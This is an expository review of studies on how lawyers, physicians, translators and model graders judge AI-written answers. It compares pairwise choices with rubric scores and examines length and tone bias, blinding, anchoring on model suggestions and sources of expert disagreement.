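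Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the drafts. Its prompt listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance) and set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The model wrote 50 drafts per task at each level, so that no result would depend on one unusually good draft.

The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one draft from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons, or about 17 lawyers per task for each method.

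| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of pairs in which the higher-level draft won (rubric ties count as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

Comparisons did better on every measure, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap in single verdicts runs from 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points.

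Two companies helped to run the study, and each has an employee among its authors. Harvey supplied the tasks, documents and rubrics. Snorkel AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, supported the project and recruited and paid 40 of the lawyers. The other 11 came from two large law firms and worked without extra pay. Harvey's involvement gives little reason to suspect a bias towards comparison, since its own rubrics performed worse. Snorkel AI's announcement of the dataset by Yang and colleagues does overstate the design. It describes verdicts from "the same experts on the same items", but no lawyer judged a task by both methods, and two lawyers rarely saw the same draft because there were so many.

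### Why the correlations are so far apart

The same verdicts produce both a gap of 0.908 to 0.150, which suggests that rubrics barely work, and one of 66.9% to 54.2%, which suggests a useful but modest advantage.

To calculate the correlations, the team first pooled all the verdicts on a task. It averaged the rubric scores at each level and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons, which gave each method one ranking of the three levels per task. For three levels without ties, the correlation with the intended ranking is

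rank correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ 4

and only four values are possible.

| Ranking a method produces | Sum of squared differences | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent, good, intermediate | 0 | 1 |
| One neighbouring pair swapped | 2 | 0.5 |
| Excellent falls to last, or intermediate rises to first | 6 | −0.5 |
| Complete reversal | 8 | −1 |

A method gets a correlation of 1 whether the lawyers favoured the better drafts by 17 votes to 0 or by 9 to 8. Pooling therefore turns a small but consistent advantage into a nearly perfect ranking. If 17 lawyers vote independently on a pair and each has a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If each has a 54.2% chance, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. The actual results were close to this. Pooled comparisons put two levels in the intended order in 91% of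 cases, and pooled rubric scores did so in 57%. Each swapped pair then lowers the correlation by 0.5, which widens the gap between the two methods further.

The assumption of independence also looks reasonable. If two lawyers each independently pick the better draft 66.9% of the time, they should agree 55.7% of the time. The lawyers actually agreed on 55.3% of pairs from the same two levels.

The relevant figures depend on how many verdicts a platform collects. A developer with 17 votes on every pair can expect something like the pooled result. A law firm that asks one lawyer to choose between two drafts should expect the lawyer to pick the intended winner about two times in three. Yang and colleagues point out that adding reviewers won't fix a rubric whose criteria don't reflect the difference in quality, because averaging more scores only makes the same wrong ranking more precise.

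Comparisons are also faster than scores, which adds to their practical advantage. At the median speeds, scoring two drafts takes about nine and a half minutes, long enough for nearly five comparisons. If five lawyers compared the drafts independently, the majority would be right about 79% of the time. The time saved shrinks when there are many drafts, because one rubric score can place a draft against all the others.

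### How much of the preference was for length

An obvious weakness of the test drafts was that better ones were longer, typically by about 40% from one level to the next. The intended winner was the longer draft in 99.3% of comparisons, so always choosing the longer draft would have beaten every method in the study. The lawyers' success rate was 66.9%, so they clearly weren't doing that, but length could still have influenced them.

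Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by reversing which draft was longer. They kept each excellent draft and had the model rewrite the intermediate one to be longer by the same number of words that it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent draft had 1,000 words and the intermediate one had 500, the new intermediate draft would have about 1,500. Twelve of the original lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons. They preferred the excellent draft 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

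To split the original preference into two parts, the team assumed that reversing the lengths reverses the effect of length and changes nothing else:

before = 50% + quality + length

after = 50% + quality − length

Half the difference between 70.3% and 43.7% is 13.3 percentage points, which is the part of the preference associated with length. The original preference was 20.3 points above chance, so about 66% of it was associated with length, leaving 7 points for everything else. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share not associated with length, and that interval doesn't allow for similarities between verdicts on the same task.

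The assumption is also doubtful, because a model that has to triple the length of a memo may add useful analysis. In that case the "intermediate" draft has improved and the lawyers were right to prefer it. So 66% isn't a measure of bias. The result still weakens the main finding considerably. With length balanced, the same assumption implies that lawyers would choose the excellent draft 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores in the main study. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the team didn't repeat the rubric scoring with lengths reversed.

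In Yang and colleagues' results, lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher-level draft in only 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years, and comparison improved on rubrics less for them than for any other group. This seems to conflict with their claim that the advantage of comparison looks more consistent among highly experienced lawyers. Perhaps senior lawyers are less swayed by length, or the three levels didn't capture what they value.

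### What the rubrics missed

In a sample of 84 rubric items, 80% matched at least one of the six qualities in the prompt, usually completeness. But drafts from different levels earned the same points on about three-quarters of individual criteria. The excellent draft earned more points than the intermediate one in 14.1% of all comparisons and fewer in 10.5%.

A defender of rubrics can reply that an intermediate memo deserves about the same score as an excellent one if it finds the same clauses and reaches the same conclusions. A defender of comparison will say that experienced lawyers care how well a memo argues, which a list of required points can't measure. JudgmentBench can't show which view is right, because the main evidence that one draft was better than another is a word in the prompt that produced it.

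The team checked the quality levels before the study. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience considered this kind of variation realistic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose excellent drafts over good ones in 69 of 100 comparisons and good over intermediate in 67 of 100. However, GPT-5.4's check also relied on comparison. When GPT-5.4 scored the lawyers' drafts with the rubrics, its rankings had an average correlation of −0.25 with the intended order, so a check with rubrics would have suggested that the drafts did not differ in quality as intended.

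GPT-5.4 did poorly with the rubric largely because of deductions. It awarded excellent drafts more points than intermediate ones, 10.3 against 9.4 on average, but also deducted more, 3.0 against 1.9. Longer drafts contain more text to find fault with. When the team removed deductions, the share of tasks in which excellent drafts outscored intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83%. For the lawyers it rose only from 57% to 63%, so deductions don't explain much of their results.

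All eight models tested as graders recovered the intended order better by comparing drafts than by scoring them. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher-level draft 89.0% of the time but gave it the higher rubric score only 46.5% of the time. These gaps look larger than the lawyers', but a model that strongly favoured length would also do very well on these drafts, because the longer draft was nearly always the better one. GPT-5.4 kept a similar advantage for comparison, 58% to 45%, on new drafts in which the six qualities varied separately, which answers the objection that real work is rarely better in every way at once.

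### When style changes but quality doesn't

Comparing two answers could help graders detect differences in quality, but it could also make them easier to distract with features unrelated to quality. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using four models as graders. They took pairs of answers, found which one a model preferred, and had another model rewrite the loser to sound more confident, use more words or flatter the user. The rewritten answer became the winner in about 35% of comparisons. When the graders scored each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 7, the order flipped in only 9% of cases.

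In another test, both answers in each pair followed all the formatting instructions, so they should have tied on that criterion. When models scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model. When the same models compared the answers directly, they called a tie in 2% to 7% of pairs, even though the prompt offered that option. Seeing two answers together encourages a grader to look for a difference, and if the answers don't differ in quality, the grader will choose between them on style.

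Scores that rarely change with style may also miss small improvements in substance, so their stability is only partly an advantage. The graders were also older open models, not experts. Still, the results are consistent with the length reversal among lawyers. Together, these findings suggest that platforms should compare answers of similar length or adjust for style before treating a preference as evidence of quality.

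### When ratings and choices conflict

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that people's ratings of answers often didn't match their choices between them. People rated answers from an early small model on a scale from 1 to 7 and separately chose between pairs of them. Across 500 pairs, the ratings and choices agreed only about 41% of the time. This suggests that the two don't measure the same thing, because otherwise a person who gave one answer a 5 and another a 4 would usually choose the first.

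The headline figure of 60% disagreement overstates the conflict between the two methods. In 45% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other gave a winner, which can easily happen with a seven-point scale. The methods gave opposite winners in 14% of pairs, but that is about a third of the pairs in which both gave a winner, too many to attribute to rounding.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that people weigh qualities differently when rating answers than when comparing them, especially when the answers are close, but their evidence doesn't settle how. The paper's abstract says that people rated dense answers higher but preferred accuracy when choosing between answers. In one of the paper's detailed examples, however, the dense answer won the comparison but got a poor rating.

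The form of evaluation also affected which model looked best. The researchers trained one scoring model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices between answers, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers to every question. When people judged the picks by choosing between answers, the model trained on choices improved on random picks by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were about 4 and 5 points respectively. A developer who trains on choices may therefore look better on a site that ranks by votes than under a rubric.

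### Paintings and translations

Two later studies had the same experts judge the same items in different ways. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each type of painting. The experts rated every painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brushwork, and also compared pairs. Their rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697. (This statistic is 1 when all reviewers produce the same ranking and 0 when there is no agreement.)

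The researchers could also check the judgements against a rough outside standard, because the experts had discussed the paintings and sorted some into high, medium and low tiers. Comparisons put three paintings, one from each tier, in the right order 92% of the time, and ratings did so 86% of the time. Each expert made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, which could explain the advantage, but Zhao and colleagues report that it remained when they equalised the numbers. The lead was larger for subjective qualities like artistic conception, as supporters of comparison would expect, but a study of paintings can't show whether comparisons are also better at detecting factual errors, such as a fatal dose in a medical answer.

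The advantage was much smaller in translation. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had three professional translators judge each translation in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or simply chose the better of the two.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Marking one at a time | Marking side by side | Choosing only |
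|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Agreement was low throughout, partly because the team had deliberately paired systems of similar quality, and choosing alone raised it very little. The three methods ranked the systems the same way in all five Chinese–English pairs and in four of the five English–German pairs. In the remaining pair, choosing alone reversed the order, but that result could easily have been due to chance.

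For someone who only wants to rank systems, the strongest argument in this study for choosing between translations is that it cost about a third less than marking one translation at a time. The comparison isn't perfectly clean because the translators did the single marking in 2023 and the rest in 2024.

The evidence favours comparison for ranking whole answers, especially when many experts vote and quality is hard to define. The advantage ranges from large to barely visible, and the largest estimate comes from drafts whose length rose with their quality. Law is moving towards comparison anyway. *LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) describes a new benchmark that ranks answers by the preferences of several lawyers, on the grounds that legal work varies in quality rather than being right or wrong, and that experts may reasonably disagree.

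### Combining the methods

In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had 15 data scientists and engineers set up model graders using both direct scoring and comparison. The participants preferred direct scoring when they wanted clarity and control over single items, and comparison when the criteria were subtle or subjective. A platform for experts can offer both, and the order in which it uses them matters.

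Evaluators can check that answers meet minimum requirements before comparing them. For example, pharmacists would first confirm that each answer about quellarin gives a safe dose, and would compare only the answers that pass. If both answers fail, neither gets a vote or rises in the ranking. Like any rubric, the check misses errors that it doesn't cover.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, turned this principle into a formula for training the search assistant of RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Minimum requirements such as factual support and basic readability produce one number, and softer qualities such as conciseness produce another. In simplified form,

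score = (product of the m minimum scores)^(1/m) × weighted average of the quality scores

Suppose an answer gets 0 for its dose, 1 for readability and 0.9 for quality. The first part is √(0 × 1) = 0, so the final score is 0. A plain average would be 0.63, which is too high for an answer that could harm someone. To keep training stable, the real formula adds a small constant, so a failed check cuts the score severely but not to exactly zero. Automatic rules and model graders supply the scores, and experts calibrate the graders with detailed scores and overall rankings. The RedNote team tested the whole system on users, so its results don't show what the gate would add to an expert panel.

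When there are many candidates, quick ratings can narrow the field. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, propose starting with thumbs up or down and moving to comparisons as the leading items emerge. An early comparison of two random candidates may only show which of the two worst is better, whereas a few ratings show roughly where each one stands. Comparisons are useful later because they separate the leaders well, which ratings do poorly. Their algorithm chooses whichever judgement should most reduce the expected loss from picking the wrong items, relative to the judgement's price. It beat the few existing methods in simulations, but simulations can't show how tired or inconsistent real experts would affect it.

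Ratings can also give a ranking the fixed scale that it lacks. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to order the paintings, then took paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on as anchors. They converted each painting's strength, q, to a score with

score = 1 + 4 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × q + b)))

where a and b make the anchors' scores match their average ratings as closely as possible. If a were 1 and b were 0, a strength of 0 would become a score of 3, and a strength of 2 would become about 4.5. Two different statistical methods gave scores that differed by 0.16 points on average with anchors and 0.28 without them. A hospital could use such a scale to set a pass mark, provided that its experts agree about the anchors. If they all overrate a fluent but unsafe answer, the whole scale will inherit the mistake.

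Side-by-side marking combines comparison with correction. When Song and colleagues showed translators two versions at once, the translators were far more likely to mark the same error consistently in both. Consistency rose from 27% to 68% for Chinese to English and from 45% to 79% for English to German. They also noticed serious Chinese–English errors that they had missed when reading one translation at a time. A pharmacist who sees "250 mg" in one answer and "500 mg" in the other has a reason to check the guideline. If both answers say "500 mg", there is no discrepancy to notice, and the pharmacist has to know the dose or look it up to tell whether it is right.

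## How the reviewing screen changes the verdict

In the study by Song and colleagues, translators judged the same words differently when the reviewing screen changed. Reviewers may already have an opinion, which a better screen collects more fully. Or they may often form their opinion while answering the platform's questions, in which case the screen's design helps determine the result.

Zouhar and Kocmi provide some evidence for the first view. They had ten bilingual speakers judge 540 translations by the same rules in two programs, Pearmut and the older Appraise, switching programs every three documents. An item took 124 seconds in Pearmut and 145 in Appraise, a gap that could be due to chance. The three translation systems averaged 95, 69 and 33 points out of 100 in Pearmut, and 92, 65 and 34 in Appraise. The researchers chose systems far apart in quality, so the test couldn't reveal a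 small distortion. Still, it suggests buttons and fonts matter little. Verdicts change much more when the screen changes what the reviewer knows, such as who wrote the answer or which words a model has flagged as errors.

### Hiding who wrote the answer

A reviewer who believes that a machine wrote an answer may look harder for faults. Cao and Zhou (2026), in *Human or machine?*, tested this on 60 master's students in translation. Half saw the true source of each text, and half saw the labels swapped. Students edited texts labelled as AI more and gave them an average of 12.35 points out of 15, against 13.67 for texts labelled as human. The effect can be smaller. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, students rated exam questions lower when the label credited ChatGPT, but all average ratings were between 5.4 and 6.0 out of 7.

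Removing an answer's label is easy, but its style can still reveal its source. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, showed three physicians 70 questions about medicines, each with an answer from a hospital's drug information service and one from ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers deleted sentences that would reveal the source and put the answers in random order, yet the physicians reliably recognised ChatGPT's. All three physicians rated the human answers higher and reported more factual errors in ChatGPT's. The errors suggest a real difference in quality, though reviewers may also check an answer more thoroughly once they recognise it as ChatGPT's.

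In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, a study of answers to radiotherapy questions, physicians correctly identified the source of 78% of clinicians' answers and 72% of a model's. They were less likely to recognise a clinician's answer if it was long, so they were probably using length as a clue. Blinding may get harder as experts use models more. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users of language models detected AI text accurately, while people who rarely or never used them did poorly and were overconfident.

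A platform could rewrite every answer in one style, but this would also change the wording that reviewers are meant to judge. It's easier to ask reviewers who they think wrote the answer. In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists guessed the authorship of 60 research abstracts and recorded how sure they were. The procedure lists the guess before the quality ratings, which draws attention to authorship just before reviewers rate quality. Asking afterwards would avoid this. Even then, a correct guess doesn't prove bias, because a pharmacist who finds a doubled dose may conclude from the error that a machine wrote the answer.

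### Order and layout

If reviewers chose the left answer 55% of the time when two answers were equally good, a model that always appeared on the left would win 55% of those comparisons. The usual remedy is to assign sides at random, as *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality* did for 71 questions about a heart disease. Chance might still put the model on the left for 44 of the 71 questions, but it would then win only about 51%. Shuffling separately for each reviewer, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) did in a small human study, reduces the remaining risk with no extra work.

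The order of the items can also affect scores. The urologists all saw the 60 abstracts in the same random order. If reviewers become harsher as they tire, they will all score the last abstracts lower, and an agreement statistic will count this as agreement about quality. Giving each reviewer a different order avoids the problem.

Showing answers together makes differences easier to see, including differences in style that have nothing to do with quality. Reviewers also have to read more before giving their first verdict. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, cite earlier research in which reviewers agreed most when they saw several answers at once, but they showed only two because they expected five full answers to overload people. Checking long reports one at a time before comparing them would help, but reviewers would have to read parts of each report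 twice.

### Ties and skips

Reviewers call ties often enough that it matters whether the screen offers the option. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, created pairs of long factual answers and planted errors in one answer of each pair. Non-expert reviewers called 18% of the comparisons ties. When they picked a winner, they chose the answer without planted errors 76.8% of the time.

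Out of 100 verdicts, that makes about 63 right, 19 wrong and 18 ties. If the platform had banned ties and reviewers had tossed a coin in those 18 cases, about 72 verdicts would have been right and 28 wrong. The better answers would still lead by 44 votes, but nobody could tell which votes were guesses. A ban helps only if reviewers who feel unsure still have some sense of which answer is better.

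*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of model graders, treats a tie as lost resolution when people agree that one of the answers is better. A tie between two equally good answers isn't a loss in this sense. A platform can separate the two cases by offering "equally good" and "can't tell" as different choices.

Letting reviewers skip a question is useful when it falls outside their field. But if they mostly skip the hardest questions, the results will mainly reflect the easier ones. The platform can prompt for a reason and send the item to another expert, though this means paying for a second reading.

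### Sources, time and fatigue

A doctor can't tell whether a summary omits an allergy without seeing the patient's record, so the clinicians in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* had the full simulated record while they rated 60 summaries each. Having the record lets reviewers judge accuracy, but reading it takes time.

Letting reviewers look things up isn't enough if the pay or schedule discourages it. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. The workers found factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers. The researchers checked a sample themselves and found factual errors in 20.3%. The job paid £0.60 per pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker had less than three minutes to read both answers and check each for seven kinds of error. A platform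 that wants fact-checking has to pay for much more time per pair.

Findeis and colleagues also suspect that time limits and fatigue affected their reviewers, but they tested web search only on model graders. Search raised the accuracy of a GPT-4o grader with a simple prompt from 63% to 81%, but one with more detailed instructions improved only from 78% to 80%. Experts might gain more or less than these graders did. A reviewer can consult a reference answer more quickly than the web, but may mark down a correct answer that differs from the reference, or repeat the reference's mistakes. Linking the reference to its source lets the reviewer check it.

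Large workloads may also lead people to miss cases. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled clues about speakers, such as diet or sex, in more than 10,000 short texts. The labels they applied were usually right, but in many categories they missed about half of the cases. The study didn't vary the workload, so fatigue is only one possible cause. Shorter sessions would be a sensible precaution, though they require more reviewers or days.

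Attention checks are no substitute for giving workers enough time. As a check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question, and workers rated it below the answer next to it more than 97% of the time. They were clearly paying attention, yet workers in the same project missed most factual errors.

### Instructions, practice and the order of questions

The mismatched answers also showed a limit of written guidelines. Workers were supposed to judge each kind of error separately, so that a correct but irrelevant answer would still pass on accuracy. But they marked the mismatched answers as factually wrong more often, which is direct evidence of the halo effect. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained reviewers as a partial remedy.

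Practice items also help reviewers get used to the task. Professional translators timed in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) made most of their gain in speed in the first 15% of the work. Platforms can fill this period with practice items and leave them out of the results. For a reviewer with ten questions to judge, two practice questions add about a fifth to the cost.

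Asking reviewers for reasons before the verdict makes them look for particular faults, which then carry more weight in the overall score. Hosking and colleagues had one group check answers for listed errors and then give an overall score, while another group gave only the score. In almost every case, the recorded errors correlated more strongly with the first group's scores than with the second group's. The researchers call this priming. Part of the difference may arise because the first group's errors and scores came from the same people, and anyone who thinks an answer contains an error will tend to score it lower.

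A hospital that wants to catch unsafe doses should ask reviewers about errors first, while a company that wants to know what professionals prefer should ask for the verdict first, lock it, and then ask for reasons. Anyone who needs both has to pay for two groups of reviewers, one for each order.

### Length, formatting and confident tone

Reviewers often prefer answers that are long, well formatted and confident. Critics see these features as distractions from the content, while others consider them part of what makes an answer useful. The clearest evidence for the critics' view concerns tone. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models from 2023 hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative, and asked crowdworkers to look for factual errors. The researchers again checked a sample themselves.

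| Tone requested | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the confident answers, but the researchers found the most errors in them. The researchers checked only 300 answers across five styles, so each of their percentages is based on at most about 60 answers. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

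Reviewers should check the facts before they give credit for a direct tone, because confidence is helpful only if the answer is right. There is still a reasonable case for valuing confidence. A pharmacist with a patient waiting needs "Take 250 mg", not three sentences of doubt. The instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals (which the table leaves out) from 3.5% to 24%, and refusals are rarely useful.

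It's less clear how easily experts are misled by tone. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that changing how confidently research papers were written, while keeping the science the same, strongly affected their reviews, but the reviewers were language models. A specialist who knows the right dose has less need to rely on tone. The physicians in the study by Krichevsky and colleagues found many errors in ChatGPT's answers, but that study didn't vary their tone.

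The evidence on formatting is weaker. *Judging the Judges* gave two people 30 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer had headings, bullets and bold text. The two people chose the formatted answer in 57% of their 60 verdicts, which could easily be chance. Four of five model graders chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. The study treats this gap as bias because human readers don't share the preference. Comparing model graders with people is a useful test of the models, but it can't show whether the human preference is sound, since people may also like headings that don't help them. A more direct test would measure how quickly and accurately pharmacists find the dose in formatted and plain answers.

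Length is even harder to separate from content. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists rated answers for comprehensiveness. An AI answer of about 290 words got a median score of 5, and a human answer of about 55 words got a median of 2. The longer answer may have deserved its higher score, because it had room to cover more. But *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, which covers 30 questions about vision loss from brain disease, found that longer or more complex answers did not necessarily get higher expert ratings.

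MedArena's adjustment for style and Yang and colleagues' reversal of draft lengths estimate how strongly style and length are linked to votes, but neither can show how much of that link is justified. A platform can come closer to measuring this by having one group check the facts in a plain-text version and another judge the clarity of the original, but each answer must then be read twice.

### Suggestions filled in by a model

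Some platforms have a model judge the answer first, and the reviewer then accepts, rejects or changes each of its suggestions. This should save time, because deleting a false alarm is easier than searching for an error. The risk is anchoring, in which people's judgements shift towards the first one they see.

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan tested this method on English-to-German translations. GPT-4 highlighted possible errors, and professional translators edited the highlights and then scored each segment from 0 to 100.

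| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Error marks per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between reviewers' scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Correlation between penalty points from their marks | 0.327 | 0.671 |
| Planted nonsense that reviewers marked | 56% | 71% |

The saving was only six seconds per segment. The researchers emphasise that the time per error mark fell by more than half, from 71 to 31 seconds, but it fell mainly because GPT-4 had supplied most of the marks.

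The translators did not accept GPT-4's suggested error marks automatically. They marked nonsense planted as a test more often with suggestions than without, although the suggestions never covered it. They accepted 84% of suggestions in the document before such a test and 73% in the one after, which suggests that they noticed the missing marks and became more careful. Their assisted scores also agreed better than unassisted scores with those from a separate professional evaluation campaign, so the method may have improved quality as well as agreement.

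But the suggestions also changed the results. Average scores fell by five points, perhaps because the highlights drew attention to faults. The assisted reviewers ranked a GPT-4-based translation system first, and it also came first when ranked by GPT-4's own marks. Zouhar and colleagues warn that the method favours systems built on the model that generates the marks, and they suggest using two different models to generate them.

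The effect was much stronger on a more subjective task. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label the themes in recorded conversations, for example about decisions to get vaccinated. Five people labelled each quote. They unanimously chose only 8% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested when they worked without help, but 38% when the screen had already highlighted those labels. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but did make them more confident.

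Researchers who used the assisted labels as an answer key would also have overrated GPT-4. The same model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well its labels match the key, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the key came from workers who had seen its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues didn't test experts, who may resist suggestions better.

Suggestions can raise agreement without making anyone more accurate. Suppose that pharmacists judge answers as safe or unsafe and are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another. Two of them agree on 68% of answers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose they see a model's suggestion that is also right 80% of the time, and each follows it blindly for a random 70% of answers. Each is still right 80% of the time, but the two now agree on 84% of answers.

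In a panel of three pharmacists working independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time, because their mistakes often cancel out. If all three see the model's suggestion, the majority is right only about 82% of the time, because they all tend to make the model's mistakes. The second panel would still look better on an agreement statistic.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used such a screen in *AISPA* to audit system prompts, the hidden instructions that developers give to chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged passages as protecting users or working against them. Each flagged passage appeared on a card with its exact text, a label and the model's reason. Trained annotators could accept, reject or modify each proposal, add a note, and mark passages that the model had missed. Three experts then reviewed the results and called an instruction problematic only if all three agreed.

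The annotators reached 93.3% agreement in a practice exercise of only 20 passages, then worked separately on different prompts. No group worked without Claude's suggestions, so the study can't show how much those suggestions shaped the final labels. Anthropic's own products came out best, averaging 62.3 protective instructions each and almost no problematic ones. Anthropic's prompts may really be more protective, but the translation study gives a reason to repeat the audit with suggestions from another company's model.

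*WhoSaidIt* describes a safer procedure, in which annotators see the model's labels only after recording their own. Their first verdict is independent, and the labels can still reveal things they overlooked. But most of the hoped-for time savings are lost, because reviewers have to do the whole job before seeing any help. A platform that can't spend that much time on every answer could withhold suggestions from a random sample and compare the verdicts with the rest. If pharmacists agree much more often when shown suggestions but catch no more wrong doses, the extra agreement is probably due to the model's influence.

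## Why experts disagree, and whose verdict should count

Pharmacists will disagree about some answers even without a model's suggestions to sway them. One view is that they disagree by mistake, because someone misread the answer, forgot the guideline or understood a criterion differently. Better instructions, practice and adjudication should then bring the verdicts together. The other view is that some of the disagreement is informative, because competent professionals differ about how much to tell a patient or how cautious to be. On this view, an organiser who forces them into one verdict hides that the question is open.

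Practice can raise agreement. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), four researchers rated criticisms of planned behavioural experiments in repeated calibration rounds. Between the third and fourth rounds, their weighted kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.77 for one type of criticism and from 0.71 to 0.85 for another. But colleagues who keep comparing their ratings may simply settle on a convention. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert compared labels that people and language models had given to the same texts, without knowing which were which. For some labels, the expert preferred the models' work even though the people had agreed well with each other. This was only one expert, whose verdicts nobody checked, but the result shows that a trained panel can agree on something another specialist would reject.

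The evidence for the other view is also indirect. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used scores that nine experts gave to business proposals for qualities such as innovativeness and market size. The researchers adjusted a small language model to predict each expert's scores, first with a description of the expert's background and then with the expert's written criteria as well. Adding the criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine. The researchers take this as a sign that experts rely on knowledge they can't put into words, so their differences may reflect real diversity in the profession. However, the experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, and a stronger model might have made better use of them.

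### Where HealthBench's physicians split

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, February 2026) analyzes 60,896 HealthBench labels from 186 physicians. Each label records whether a physician thought a reply met a particular criterion. The labels cover 29,511 pairings of a reply with a criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, which means few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of splits by just 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%.

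Borgohain and Mariathas describe this remainder as noise in physicians' judgement, but their statistical model has no term for the reply itself. If one reply tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, both physicians will pass the first and fail the second. The difference between the two replies counts towards the 81.8% even though the physicians agree completely.

The published figures allow a rough correction. Since 77% of labels were passes, two physicians labelling at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of cases. They actually disagreed on 22.5%, so about 36% of the variation (1 − 22.5 ÷ 35.4) comes from differences between cases, not between physicians judging the same case. Criteria account for 15.8 percentage points of that 36%. The other 20 or so points come from differences between replies that both physicians recognised, and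 make up about a quarter of the variation that criteria don't explain.

The rest is disagreement, but no physician judged the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of it reflects lasting differences of opinion and how much reflects passing lapses of attention. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same borderline sample again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. A platform can measure this inconsistency by having reviewers judge a few of the same answers again some weeks later.

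Many of the splits occur on borderline replies. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases where nearly all labels for a reply were passes, and on 38.5% where fewer than half were. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the same votes define both quality and disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas left each case out of its own quality measure, quality explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

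Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar with *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark. Two groups of physicians applied the same yes/no criteria to answers from 11 models. Their agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on the model, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. The disputed answers were often broadly plausible but left emergency thresholds or limits on medication implicit. The mix of physicians also varied from model to model, which may explain some of the difference in agreement.

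The clearest result concerns missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians sorted some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

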